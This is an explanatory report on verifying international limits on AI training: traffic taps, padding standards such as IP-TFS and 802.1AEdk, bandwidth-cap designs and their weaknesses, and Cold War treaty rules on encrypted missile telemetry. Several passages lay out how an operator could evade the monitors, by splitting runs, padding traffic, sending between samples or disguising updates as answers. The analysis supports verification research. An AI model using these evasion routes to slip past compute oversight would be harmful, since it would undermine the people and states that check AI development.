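The main obstacle Epoch AI identifies would matter much less to a state or a large AI company, which already owns the chips. It could also link a few very large sites instead of thousands of small ones. Rahman cites an earlier study that found this technically feasible, using the example of 23 data centers joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Sites of that size would be hard to hide, so the inspector would have to establish whether they were training one model together.

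An operator could also divide a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. It warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means within a decade. No single provider would see the whole run, so an inspector would have to compare traffic records from all of them to find exchanges that happen at the same time.

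## What do padding and constant-rate transmission do to the evidence?

Low-communication training leaves an inspector less traffic to measure, while padding adds traffic but makes it less informative. With constant-rate transmission, the fullest form of padding, a link carries the same number of equal-sized packets every second, whether the operator is training a model, serving users or doing nothing.

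An operator may have honest reasons to pad traffic or send it at a constant rate. Pouryousef and colleagues found that traffic sizes and timing can reveal which model is answering, and they can also reveal what a user is asking about. *MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022) lists similar exposures on ordinary networks, where an observer can link traffic to individuals, applications and how active an application is. Seaman, who chaired the IEEE's network security group, described the protection's intended users as facing "highly motivated adversaries with considerable resources". A rival state's inspector fits that description, so padding alone is poor evidence of a violation.

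### Standards that hide size and timing

IPsec's packet format, ESP, has included tools for hiding traffic patterns since 2005. Kent (2005) calls this traffic flow confidentiality in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*. A sender can hide a packet's original length by adding padding inside the encrypted part. It can also send dummy packets, which carry the code 59 in place of a protocol type. The receiver decrypts the code and discards the packet, but someone tapping the link can't distinguish it from a real one. Kent requires every ESP sender to be able to produce dummy packets, and notes that the most secure option is to send equal-sized packets at a constant rate.

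ESP padding wastes a lot of bandwidth because each padded packet holds at most one original packet. Hopps calculates in *RFC 9347* that padding a 40-byte packet to fill a 9,000-byte one adds 22,265% to its size. The RFC defines a more efficient method, IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS), which joins waiting packets into one stream and cuts it into equal pieces. In Hopps's example, packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes go into four equal packets with room for 1,400 bytes each. Only the last needs any padding (800 bytes). An observer sees four packets of the same length and can't tell that there were five originals.

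With 9,000-byte packets, the IP-TFS headers add 0.65% to the data. The sender adds padding only when it has no data waiting. *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)* documents the method for strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program.

Hopps allows IP-TFS to send at a strictly constant rate only where the user controls the whole network path, because in that mode the sender doesn't slow down for congestion. A data center operator usually meets that condition on its own fabric. Elsewhere, IP-TFS adjusts its rate to congestion, and an observer can see the adjustments. They reveal little about the hidden traffic unless that traffic itself affects the congestion.

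IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023) adds similar protection to MACsec, one cable at a time. IEEE's *MAC Privacy Protection* (2022) describes two modes. A "privacy frame" hides the original MAC addresses and can pad the frame to a set boundary. A "privacy channel" sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals. The operator chooses a mode for each priority level, and higher-priority traffic can interrupt a channel, so some of the original timing might remain visible. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux* describes a project to bring the standard to Linux.

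Equipment for long fibre links commonly sends an unbroken stream of fixed-size frames, with filler where there is no data. If the equipment encrypts the whole stream at the optical layer, an observer can't distinguish data from filler. Ordinary Ethernet also sends filler between packets, but MACsec leaves that filler unencrypted, so a tap can still find where each packet starts and ends. Optical encryption protects only the fibre between the two encrypting devices, so a tap between the switch and the encrypting device would record ordinary packets.

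The table shows what a tap on the protected link could still record:

| Method | Packet sizes | Timing | Endpoints | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP padding alone | Padded sizes only | Visible | Same as ordinary ESP | Data plus padding |
| ESP with constant-rate dummies | One fixed size | Constant | Same as ordinary ESP | Set by the chosen rate |
| IP-TFS at a constant rate | One fixed size | Constant | Tunnel ends | Set by the chosen rate |
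| IP-TFS with congestion control | One fixed size | Changes with congestion | Tunnel ends | Changes with congestion |
| 802.1AEdk privacy frame | Original size hidden if padded | Visible | Ends of the cable | Data plus any padding |
| 802.1AEdk privacy channel | One fixed size | Regular, apart from interruptions | Ends of the cable | Mostly set by the chosen rate |
| Optical-layer encryption | No visible packets | Continuous signal | Ends of the fibre | Always the full line rate |

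### What defenses against website fingerprinting cost

Researchers have measured the overhead of padding mostly on Tor. The defenses BuFLO and Tamaraw send packets at a constant rate. RegulaTor sends them in surges, and the rate within each surge falls on a preset schedule. FRONT and WTF-PAD insert dummy packets at partly random times and never delay real ones.

In the next table, the BuFLO figures and the early WTF-PAD accuracy come from *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015). The other overheads and early accuracies come from *RegulaTor* (2020). The strongest published attack on each defense comes from the collection in *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025). The tests used about 100 sites, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

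| Defense | Added data | Added delay | Best attack in the early test | Strongest attack by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 348% | 145% | 19% | Not listed |
| Tamaraw | 196% | 37% | 17% | 25% |
| RegulaTor (heavy setting) | 80% | 7% | 25% | 67% |
| FRONT (heavy setting) | 119% | 0% | 70% | 96% |
| WTF-PAD | 54% | 0% | 26% | 97% |

The studies used different recordings and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The change over time is much clearer. WTF-PAD looked strong in 2015, but five years later a neural network identified 94% of the visits it protected.

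Light padding fails because it leaves much of the original packet order intact. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on packet directions alone. It identified 94.1% of undefended visits and 54.2% of visits protected by FRONT. When they shuffled the packets within each protected visit and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 7.6%, even though the number of packets in each direction hadn't changed.

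Tamaraw has resisted attacks better because it also pads each page load to one of a limited set of lengths. Two loads with the same padded length look identical, so no classifier can separate them, but an attacker can still use differences between padded lengths. A data center link that runs at one rate all year wouldn't reveal those differences, because its traffic never ends.

This protection adds substantial data and delay on Tor. Khajavi and Wang measured 106% more data and 53% more delay with one of Tamaraw's original settings, and averages of 258% and 199% with the coarsest set of lengths. Their own version, which switches to lighter padding once it recognises the kind of page, reduced those averages to 223% and 135%. Simulations may understate these overheads. The 2015 study estimated 130% more data and 173% more delay for CS-BuFLO, a variant of BuFLO, whereas *WFDefProxy* (2021) cites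 more than 200% for both in a full implementation.

How well these defenses work also depends on the traffic. In *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several of them for ordinary web connections and tested them on 100 pages from each of five websites. With defenses in the user's browser, the best attackers couldn't narrow a visit to fewer than 26 candidate pages on four of the sites, but the fifth had less protection. Neither an operator nor an inspector could tell from tests on web pages whether a setting would hide gradients.

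The attackers in these tests also trained on traffic with the defense switched on. To do as well against light padding, an inspector would need recordings of known workloads made with the operator's own padding.

### How chatbot providers responded

Chatbot providers chose light padding. After the earlier token-length attack, Cloudflare added a field called "p", containing text of random length, to each streamed message. When McDonald and Bar Or disclosed their 2025 attack, OpenAI added a similar field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft Azure copied it. Mistral added a "p" field, and xAI also deployed a protection.

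McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was among the hardest models to protect:

| Defense | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They nevertheless judged that Azure's padding had weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. A score of 93% can be consistent with that judgment because rare topics are much harder to find. The Azure version without padding scored 93.4% in their main experiment. At that score, they estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms. If the eavesdropper found 10%, about 98% of the alarms would be false.

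McDonald and Bar Or preferred dummy packets to constant timing because users would still receive each token without delay. These defenses change little for an inspector counting bytes. Even if padding doubled the size of every message, 64 GPUs serving text would still send less than 1/500 of the data sent by 64 GPUs in the 70-billion-weight training example.

### What full padding would cost on a scale-out fabric

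In that training example, each accelerator sends 4.3 GB of gradients per 10-second step. A 400 Gb/s port can send 500 GB in that time, so keeping it full would mean sending about 116 times as much data as the gradients require. A lower constant rate would need less padding but would delay the exchange:

| Constant rate per port | Sent in 10 seconds | Time to send 4.3 GB of gradients |
|---|---|---|
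| 50 GB/s (full speed) | 500 GB | 0.09 seconds |
| 5 GB/s | 50 GB | 0.9 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 10 GB | 4.3 seconds |

At 1 GB/s, a step could take about 40% longer if the accelerators had to wait for the whole exchange. Other kinds of traffic, such as pipeline transfers, would need a higher rate.

The figure of 116 overstates the burden at full speed. Tor's relays share scarce bandwidth, but a cluster's operator has already paid for its cables, which are often idle. If real data takes priority over dummy packets, it loses little speed. A real packet might wait 0.18 microseconds for a 9,000-byte dummy to finish, and the extra headers would take up about 1% of the link or less. The operator would also need hardware that can pad at 400 Gb/s, and would use more electricity. There seem to be no published measurements of either cost for an AI cluster.

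The load that padding adds to the network also depends on where the padding is removed. With 802.1AEdk, each switch removes the padding and adds new padding on the next cable, so dummy frames never take capacity from real traffic inside the switch. With IPsec between network cards, dummy packets cross the whole fabric and could overload any part that has less capacity than the cards attached to it.

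Hiding which cards communicate would take far more bandwidth. Kent warns that constant-rate padding is impractical when a site has many encrypted associations, because each one takes a share of the bandwidth. If every pair of the example's 4,096 cards had an identical stream, each card would have to divide its 50 GB/s among 4,095 destinations, leaving about 12 MB/s for each. Sending 4.3 GB to one neighbour would then take almost six minutes. Full padding is therefore much more plausible on each cable, or in a few tunnels between pods, than between every pair of accelerators.

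### A padded total is still an upper bound

Padding can add bytes to a link but can't remove any:

data sent = bytes counted − headers − padding

Headers and padding only add bytes, so the data sent can't exceed the bytes counted. Suppose a tap counts 2 TB leaving a pod in a day. In the training example, a copy that exchanged gradients at every step would send about 2,400 TB a day, so the pod can't have contained such a copy, even if none of the 2 TB was padding. If the tap counted 2,400 TB, the inspector couldn't conclude that the pod was training, because nearly all of those bytes might be padding.

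Because the traffic total includes padding, a high total can't prove a violation, though a low one can rule some out. An honest operator that pads its traffic also can't use the total to show that it sent little real data.

The bound applies only to links with a working tap, and it doesn't restrict what the operator does with the bytes it allows. For example, the low-communication version of the same run, with 500 inner steps and four-bit numbers, would send about 1.2 TB a day and fit within the 2 TB. Packet timing could also carry a few bits that a byte count misses, but these are few compared with the roughly 33,000 bits in a full packet.

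More padding loosens the upper bound on how much real data the operator sent. A constantly full 400 Gb/s port sends 4,320 TB a day, so the inspector learns only that the operator sent no more real data than that.

An enforced bandwidth cap limits how much real data a pod can send, even if the inspector can't tell that data from padding. At 100 MB/s, a pod can send at most 8.6 TB a day, and any padding uses up part of that allowance.

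If every pod sends equal packets at the same constant rate, the bursts, pauses and synchrony of training disappear from the recordings, so a traffic-pattern classifier flags compliant and violating pods equally often. With ten violations in 10,000 pod-weeks, only 0.1% of its alarms would be real, the same share as if the inspector had picked pods at random. Monitoring for longer wouldn't help, because each new week of recordings would look like the last.

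## Are byte counts and bandwidth caps enough for verification?

A bandwidth cap still works when an operator pads its traffic, so an agreement could let each pod send enough data to serve users but too little to train a model with other pods. How well this works depends on how high the cap must be for ordinary inference and on what a pod can train by itself.

### From the fixed set to the capped pod

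Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but that nobody can easily connect to other chips. The manufacturer would build in the limit, so it wouldn't apply to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart proposed changing the network equipment around existing chips instead. Each pod would connect to the outside through a switch with two settings: about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) for normal work, and full speed, such as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), for loading a model. Inspectors would check the setting with cameras and random visits, without seeing any code, weights or data.

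An operator can reverse changes to network equipment, so a country that left the agreement could quickly restore its fast links. Scher and Thiergart see this as a weakness but also an advantage, because governments may sign more readily if they can withdraw. A hidden radio would be a more immediate problem, since a 500 Mb/s link, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for some distributed training. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

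### How Scher and Thiergart arrived at 1 Mb/s

Their example pod has 128 H100 GPUs, the number that shared one copy of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model for most of its training. They calculated the cap in four steps:

1. The gradients take up about 810 GB at two bytes per weight. With one training step every 6.2 seconds, each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s.
2. For inference, 16 GPUs can read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so 128 GPUs could read 40,000. A token needs at most 17 bits, which makes 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s).
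3. Better training methods might exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. The pod would then need only 13.1 MB/s for training.
4. A cap of 125 kB/s, or 1 Mb/s, would slow even this efficient run about 100 times.

The third step is the least certain because Scher and Thiergart multiplied results from separate experiments, and the compression result came from adjusting existing models rather than training new ones. This step reduces the gap between training and inference from about 1.5 million-fold to about 150-fold.

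In pipeline training, intermediate results pass from pod to pod. If these results were 5,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a cap of 125 kilobytes per second would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still far below the 2.6 million per second that Meta's run processed.

The cap leaves little bandwidth for inference. nacicankaya assumed that each output token leaves in a 250-byte wrapper. At that size, the roughly 8,000 tokens per second that Scher and Thiergart's pod generates would take 2 MB/s, 16 times their cap. An operator could send bare tokens out of the pod and add the wrappers elsewhere, but would have to change its serving software.

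Loading the Llama model under the cap would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange gradients during these periods, although they would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps in between. The original DiLoCo experiments tested no more than 2,000 steps between exchanges. Allowing only incoming data at full speed would be a simple safeguard, since loading a model doesn't require the pod to send much out.

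### Four GPUs in two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026, in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, and joined them with a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds. Most of the results are five-minute averages:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
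|---|---|
| Further training of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and of a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training of the same Llama model, with 500 steps between exchanges | Nothing, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Distributed text inference | About 10 kB/s, with brief spikes |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer pauses than for images |

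The tests of image and video generation addressed Scher and Thiergart's concern that a bandwidth cap might rule out these services. Videos are large, but a GPU takes so long to generate one that it sends out little data per second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its traffic spikes still set off the 1 MB/s alert.

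Another suggestion is a hard cap of 1 MB/s. Sending 10 TB would then take 116 days, which would make ordinary training impractical, but sending 100 GB would take only 28 hours. For a model small enough to train with 100 GB of DiLoCo traffic, an alert that leads to an inspection would therefore do more against DiLoCo than the cap.

A better-disguised run might have avoided both alerts. Newer versions of DiLoCo send four bits per weight and spread the transfer over time. For 8 billion weights, each exchange would be 4 GB. If the servers exchanged weights every 1,000 steps and each step took 10 seconds, each server would send 0.4 MB/s, or 1.4 GB an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only the basic method and say they don't know how little traffic a dangerous run would need.

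The thresholds also wouldn't suit larger pods. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, 72 GPUs serving users would produce about 1.4 MB/s of text, enough to set off the 1 MB/s alert. Even on the test servers, image generation at a steady 700 kB/s would exceed the hourly limit.

They list several other weaknesses:

- The monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers, where the operator could easily falsify the readings.
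- An operator could send data between the 15-second samples until it reached the hourly limit. A hard cap would not have this gap.
- The software watched only the main network card and PCIe, so it would miss traffic on a management network.
- Loading a model exceeded the limit, even for permitted inference.
- The test didn't include reinforcement learning, scientific computing or many of the techniques that large AI services use.

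Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company could deploy bandwidth-limiting software with a couple of person-weeks. Such software may be enough for a voluntary commitment, but rival states would need a limiter that the operator can't alter. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo Design has prototyped a hardware version that uses network cards with their own processors to limit each server tray's bandwidth.

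### Lucid Computing's random router

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026) describes a design with a much higher cap and a second obstacle, random routing. Each pod is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, capped at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Pods can't contact one another directly, and all incoming data passes through a router that sends each request to a random pod.

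Lucid based the cap on the most bandwidth a busy pod would need. Reading text at full speed would bring in about 5 to 6 MB/s, and reading many images might bring in 30 to 60 MB/s. Outgoing traffic would be about 1 to 2 MB/s for text and up to 10 MB/s for a service that returns long lists of numbers. The cap is at least twice the highest estimate.

The design is meant to stop an operator from training a model about ten times the size of the current frontier. Lucid takes the frontier to be 6 trillion weights, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable, so the forbidden model has 60 trillion. The main calculation goes like this:

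1. With no limit on communication, one pod could process 12,000 tokens per second of this model's training.
2. Training needs about 480 TB of memory and a pod has 30.5 TB, so at least 16 pods must share one copy of the model.
3. Each token's intermediate results cross from pod to pod 15 times on the way forward and 15 times on the way back. After fourfold compression, each crossing takes about 8 kB.
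4. Each pod would therefore need about 2.9 GB/s, roughly 24 times the cap.
5. Each result is useful only to a pod with the next part of the model. A random router picks such a pod about once in 16 tries, so the slowdown grows to about 370 times.

Lucid rounds this figure down to "at least 350x" and expects the real one to be higher. At 370x, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 720,000 GPUs for about four years.

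This analysis comes from the company that designed the system, Lucid, which has not yet built it or had anyone try to defeat it. An AI model, Claude, generated the appendix that contains the calculation, and the argument about random routing is a heuristic, not a proof. With more compression and an unusually narrow model, the estimated slowdown falls to about 140 times. If the operator can choose which pods share a router, it can put the same part of the model in all of them, and the slowdown could be as low as 25 times. Lucid therefore wants an auditor to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

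The slowdown also depends heavily on the target. For a model only twice the size of the frontier, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 75 times, if the intermediate results stay the same size.

Operators would have to accept some inconvenience. A pod could run only the model, so web searches and code execution would happen elsewhere. A follow-up question might reach a different pod, so the whole conversation would have to be sent again. The design also rules out services that process prompts in one pod and generate answers in another, because the data sent between them can be as large as gradient traffic.

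Two states that distrust each other could each build their own limiter and install the two in series on the same cable. The stricter limit would always apply, so neither state would have to trust the other's device.

### How large a model fits under each cap?

The three caps differ a thousandfold, which matters for low-communication training. Suppose every pod holds a full copy of the model and exchanges four-bit updates through a server outside the pods. With 500 steps of 10 seconds between exchanges, a pod has to send half a byte per weight every 5,000 seconds. The last column shows the largest model that pods could train together under each cap without slowing down, if they had enough memory:

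| Design | Pod | Cap in each direction | Highest inference traffic expected | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kB/s | 85 kB/s | 1.25 billion weights |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 700 kB/s | 10 billion weights |
| Lucid Computing | 72 Blackwell GPUs | 125 MB/s | 60 MB/s | 1.25 trillion weights |

With 100 steps between exchanges, which is closer to what developers have used for larger models, the figures would be five times smaller.

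The table points to a gap in Lucid's design. A model with 600 billion weights needs about 7.2 TB for ordinary training at 12 bytes per weight, so it fits in one pod's 13.5 TB of GPU memory. An update at four bits per weight is 300 GB, which takes 40 minutes to send at 125 MB/s. That is as long as 240 training steps, but the pod can keep training while it sends the update.

Random routing would do little to prevent this. Every pod needs the same averaged update, so whichever pod receives a piece can use it, whereas in pipeline training each message has to reach a particular part of the model. Pods could also send out their own updates disguised as answers, since the design doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. This calculation suggests that DiLoCo-style training could still run efficiently across many pods for models that fit in one pod, although Lucid Computing says the cap and router would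 prevent such models from training efficiently that way.

A lower cap on outgoing traffic would narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest setting separate limits for each direction. A cap of 20 MB/s, twice Lucid's highest estimate for outgoing inference traffic, would reduce the largest model in the table from 1.25 trillion weights to 200 billion.

### What can happen inside one pod

A bandwidth cap limits how well pods can work together, but not how much each one can compute. By Lucid's figures, a single 72-GPU rack can perform about 9 × 10²⁴ training operations in a year. It would pass 10²⁴, the limit in one proposed international agreement, in about 40 days without sending any data out. A pod of 128 H100s, running at the per-GPU speed of Meta's Llama run, would reach the same limit in about seven months.

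For a limit that low, an inspector would need smaller pods or some way to check the work inside them. Smaller pods are awkward because efficient inference for the largest models now needs dozens of GPUs. The difficulty will grow as racks get faster. A bandwidth cap works better for preventing runs that need hundreds of racks, such as Lucid's example of 10²⁷ operations, which would take one rack 110 years.

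Newer training methods are also harder to limit this way. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, and the training software uses scores for those answers to adjust the weights. Capped pods could generate the answers and send them as ordinary text to a cluster elsewhere, which would adjust the weights. The cluster would then have to send the new weights back to the pods. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, this would take about two hours at 125 MB/s and three months at 125 kB/s. If the operator trained only a small add-on with a thousandth of the weights, it would take 8 seconds at the higher speed and a little over two hours at the lower one.

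Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with synthetic data. If most of a future model's computing goes into generating its training data, that work would count as ordinary inference under a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that limits may not work against reinforcement learning and small add-ons, which they leave for later study.

Erasing each pod's memory at regular intervals could make training inside a pod harder, because the operator would have to save the half-trained model outside the pod before each wipe and reload it afterwards. For the 600-billion-weight example, moving 7.2 TB under Lucid's cap would take 16 hours in each direction. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists frequent memory wipes among three measures that verification research should focus on. The other two are reliable proof of how chips use their time and memory, and highly accurate recomputation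 of outputs. According to the article, bandwidth limits also might not slow AI research once powerful AI systems can invent new algorithms quickly.

### What timing and content would add

Timing analysis might help where volume is ambiguous. If an operator's inference service needs heavy traffic between pods, a byte count can't distinguish it from training. Bursts that occur across many pods at once, every few seconds, could indicate training, unless the operator pads the traffic.

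Scher and Thiergart propose making classifiers more reliable by giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code. The inspectors would confirm what a cluster was running, such as a particular model on 128 H100s, and record its power use or network traffic. Later activity would have to match one of these approved signatures. The inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site for a while with restricted communication. Every new type of workload would require another visit.

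Some signals that distinguish training from inference are easy to fake. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator could slow training to match inference, which would only double the training time. A well-chosen bandwidth cap is meant to slow training by a factor of 100 or more, and it does so whether or not anyone recognises the training.

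In a content check, a trusted cluster reruns a sample of the work that a tap recorded. This can answer questions that traffic volume and timing cannot. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for rival states that could be added to existing data centers and would keep the operator's data private. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes in it.

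These checks need readable data, and repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs. Recording the traffic takes far more equipment than counting it. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server needed at least 16 processor threads to fingerprint all the packets on one 400 Gb/s link, even with large packets.

The table compares what each approach could contribute to different treaty questions. It assumes that taps cover every link out of a pod:

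| Treaty question | Byte counts and caps | Timing analysis | Content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are many pods jointly training a model too large for any one of them? | Yes, if the cap is low enough | Possibly, unless the operator hides the pattern | Yes, in principle |
| Are pods jointly training a model that fits in each of them? | Only with a very low cap | Untested for DiLoCo-style training | Yes, in principle |
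| Is one pod training a model by itself? | No | Not from outside the pod | Yes, if the checks account for all its computing time |
| Is the operator using inference to improve a model? | No | Unlikely | Partly, if inspectors can also check where the outputs go |
| Which model is answering users? | No | Only among known systems | Yes |
| Did the deployed model pass its safety tests? | No | No | Yes, if inspectors can match it to the tested model |
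| Is there a hidden data center? | No | No | No |

Baker and colleagues identified matching a cluster's traffic to its declared work as an unsolved problem, and it remains one. They also want verification to cover rules about a model's properties, which byte counts can't check, such as a requirement to test whether the model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction.

Other agreements would require more than a bandwidth cap can provide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposal to halt risky development of superhuman AI, under which a coalition of states would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cap could prevent registered racks from being combined for one huge training run, but each rack would still be large enough to do prohibited work alone.

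For an agreement that forbids only models well beyond the current frontier, a cap could be enough at declared sites if the pods are small and inspectors can rule out hidden links. A cap could also start much sooner than content checks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the equipment would take less than two years to develop, and Lucid presents its design as a first phase before taps and recomputation. If the agreement also covers smaller models or reinforcement learning, the states would need taps and recomputation from the start, or have to accept that nobody is checking those rules through the network.

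## How did arms-control treaties handle encrypted monitoring data?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for years over which telemetry a country may encrypt when a rival is checking its weapons. Telemetry here means the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight so that its engineers can see how it performed. Each country also listened to the other's telemetry to learn what a new missile could carry.

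Acceleration data was especially revealing. Suppose a missile's bus, the part that carries and releases the warheads, weighs 2,000 kg when loaded and its engine produces a steady thrust of 4,000 newtons. It accelerates at 2.00 metres per second squared (m/s²). When it releases a 200 kg warhead, its acceleration rises to 2.22 m/s². Anyone who can read the accelerometer data can count the releases and work out that each warhead weighs about a tenth as much as the loaded bus.

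### SALT II and the word "impedes"

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Several of its limits depended on facts that telemetry could reveal. For example, a missile counted as having multiple warheads if it had been flight-tested with two or more warheads that could be aimed separately.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union allowed the other's inspectors onto its missile bases, so each relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and listening posts. Article XV of *SALT II* (1979) prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded this kind of verification. An agreed interpretation attached to the article left each country free to encrypt its telemetry, the data transmitted during missile tests, except where doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

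The treaty did not list the measurements that verification required. A missile might transmit dozens, and a country could reasonably say that others had no right to know the temperature inside its guidance unit. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Krass noted that states reserved the right to block intelligence gathering unrelated to their treaty obligations. Vague rules about verification methods made it hard to say where that right ended.

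The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data that the United States needed. When Moscow asked which measurements it meant, Washington would not say, because the answer would have shown what its listening posts could pick up and how its analysts used it. SALT II had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could not settle this one without the information Washington wanted to protect.

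The SALT II treaty never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote in January 1980, shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The American and Soviet governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits for the time being.

### START I listed what had to be readable

START I, signed in July 1991, replaced the test of whether encryption impeded verification with specific rules. Article X, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, let the testing country choose what its missile measured, but required it to broadcast all of those measurements. It banned four ways of keeping them from the other side:

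- encryption
- jamming
- a radio beam too narrow for the other side to receive
- "encapsulation", which means storing the data on board, for instance in a capsule that the testers recover later.

The testing country also had to hand over recordings within 50 days of every flight, a deadline the two sides later extended to 65 days. The treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required an explanation of the data format, including the number of bits in each word and any compression method. The country had to identify each measurement that showed acceleration or the timing of warhead releases and explain how to convert it into physical units. It also had to supply an acceleration profile with at least five values per second, accurate to better than 0.1 m/s² if possible. That would be precise enough to show a single warhead release in the example above.

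A country that found a recording incomplete or unreadable could complain, and the other side had 30 days to explain or send a new copy. Each country also had to let the other acquire suitable playback equipment. A country could check the recordings it received by mail against the broadcasts its own antennas had picked up. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* gives this reason for requiring broadcasts even from warheads that also stored data on board.

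START I did allow each country to encrypt or encapsulate data from up to eleven flight tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. Countries could encrypt data only from tests of missile types no longer in service, plus two tests a year of one current type. A country could not switch to a different current type until it retired the first one.

On those tests, the protocol let a country encrypt data only from the front section of the missile, where the warheads sit, and only after that section had separated from the bus or the last rocket stage. Data about the stages and the bus always had to be readable. The protocol also prohibited a warhead from broadcasting data about the stages or the bus, so a country could not move required measurements into a channel it was allowed to encrypt.

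### New START made telemetry a yearly sample

START I expired on December 5, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Its successor, New START, signed in April 2010, needed telemetry much less because it did not limit the weight a missile could carry, and inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles.

Article IX of New START provided for an exchange of telemetry by mutual agreement. According to the US government's analysis, *New START ABA*, the two countries would share data on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, prohibited encryption on any launch that a country was considering for the exchange. On all other launches, the country could hide the data by any method. The annex excluded all data from the warheads. It still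 required a description of the data format, but no longer required the physical meaning of the measurements or an acceleration profile.

In practice, the countries exchanged the minimum amount of data. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint committee, made eight annual decisions between 2012 and 2019, each providing for the exchange of data on one launch per country. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected to the first decision, arguing that Russia would probably share data from tests of ageing missiles and withhold data on new ones. The annex allowed this because the country conducting the launches chose which ones to share data on.

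| | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a country encrypt test telemetry? | Yes, unless this impeded verification | No, apart from limited exceptions | Yes, except on launches it might share |
| Did it have to hand over recordings? | No | Yes, after every flight test | For an agreed number of launches, at most five a year |
| Did it have to explain the data? | No | Yes, including the meaning of key measurements | Yes, but the list covered only the format |
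| When was the treaty in force? | Never | 1994 to 2009 | 2011 to 2026 |

New START took effect on February 5, 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it once, for five years (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) pointed out that this left the two countries without an agreed limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue about a replacement. Talks still had not begun by late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

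### Sensors on the other side's territory

Telemetry came from the monitored country's own equipment. Separate work dealt with sensors that an inspector leaves on another country's territory, which are more like a network tap in a data center.

Under a treaty banning underground nuclear tests, a host country might let an inspector bury a seismometer on its land. The host could replace the readings with ones from a quiet day, so the inspector needs proof that the data is genuine. Encrypting the data would reveal such tampering if the method also detected changes. But the host would then be transmitting messages it couldn't read from a foreign device, which might be reporting troop movements as well as earthquakes.

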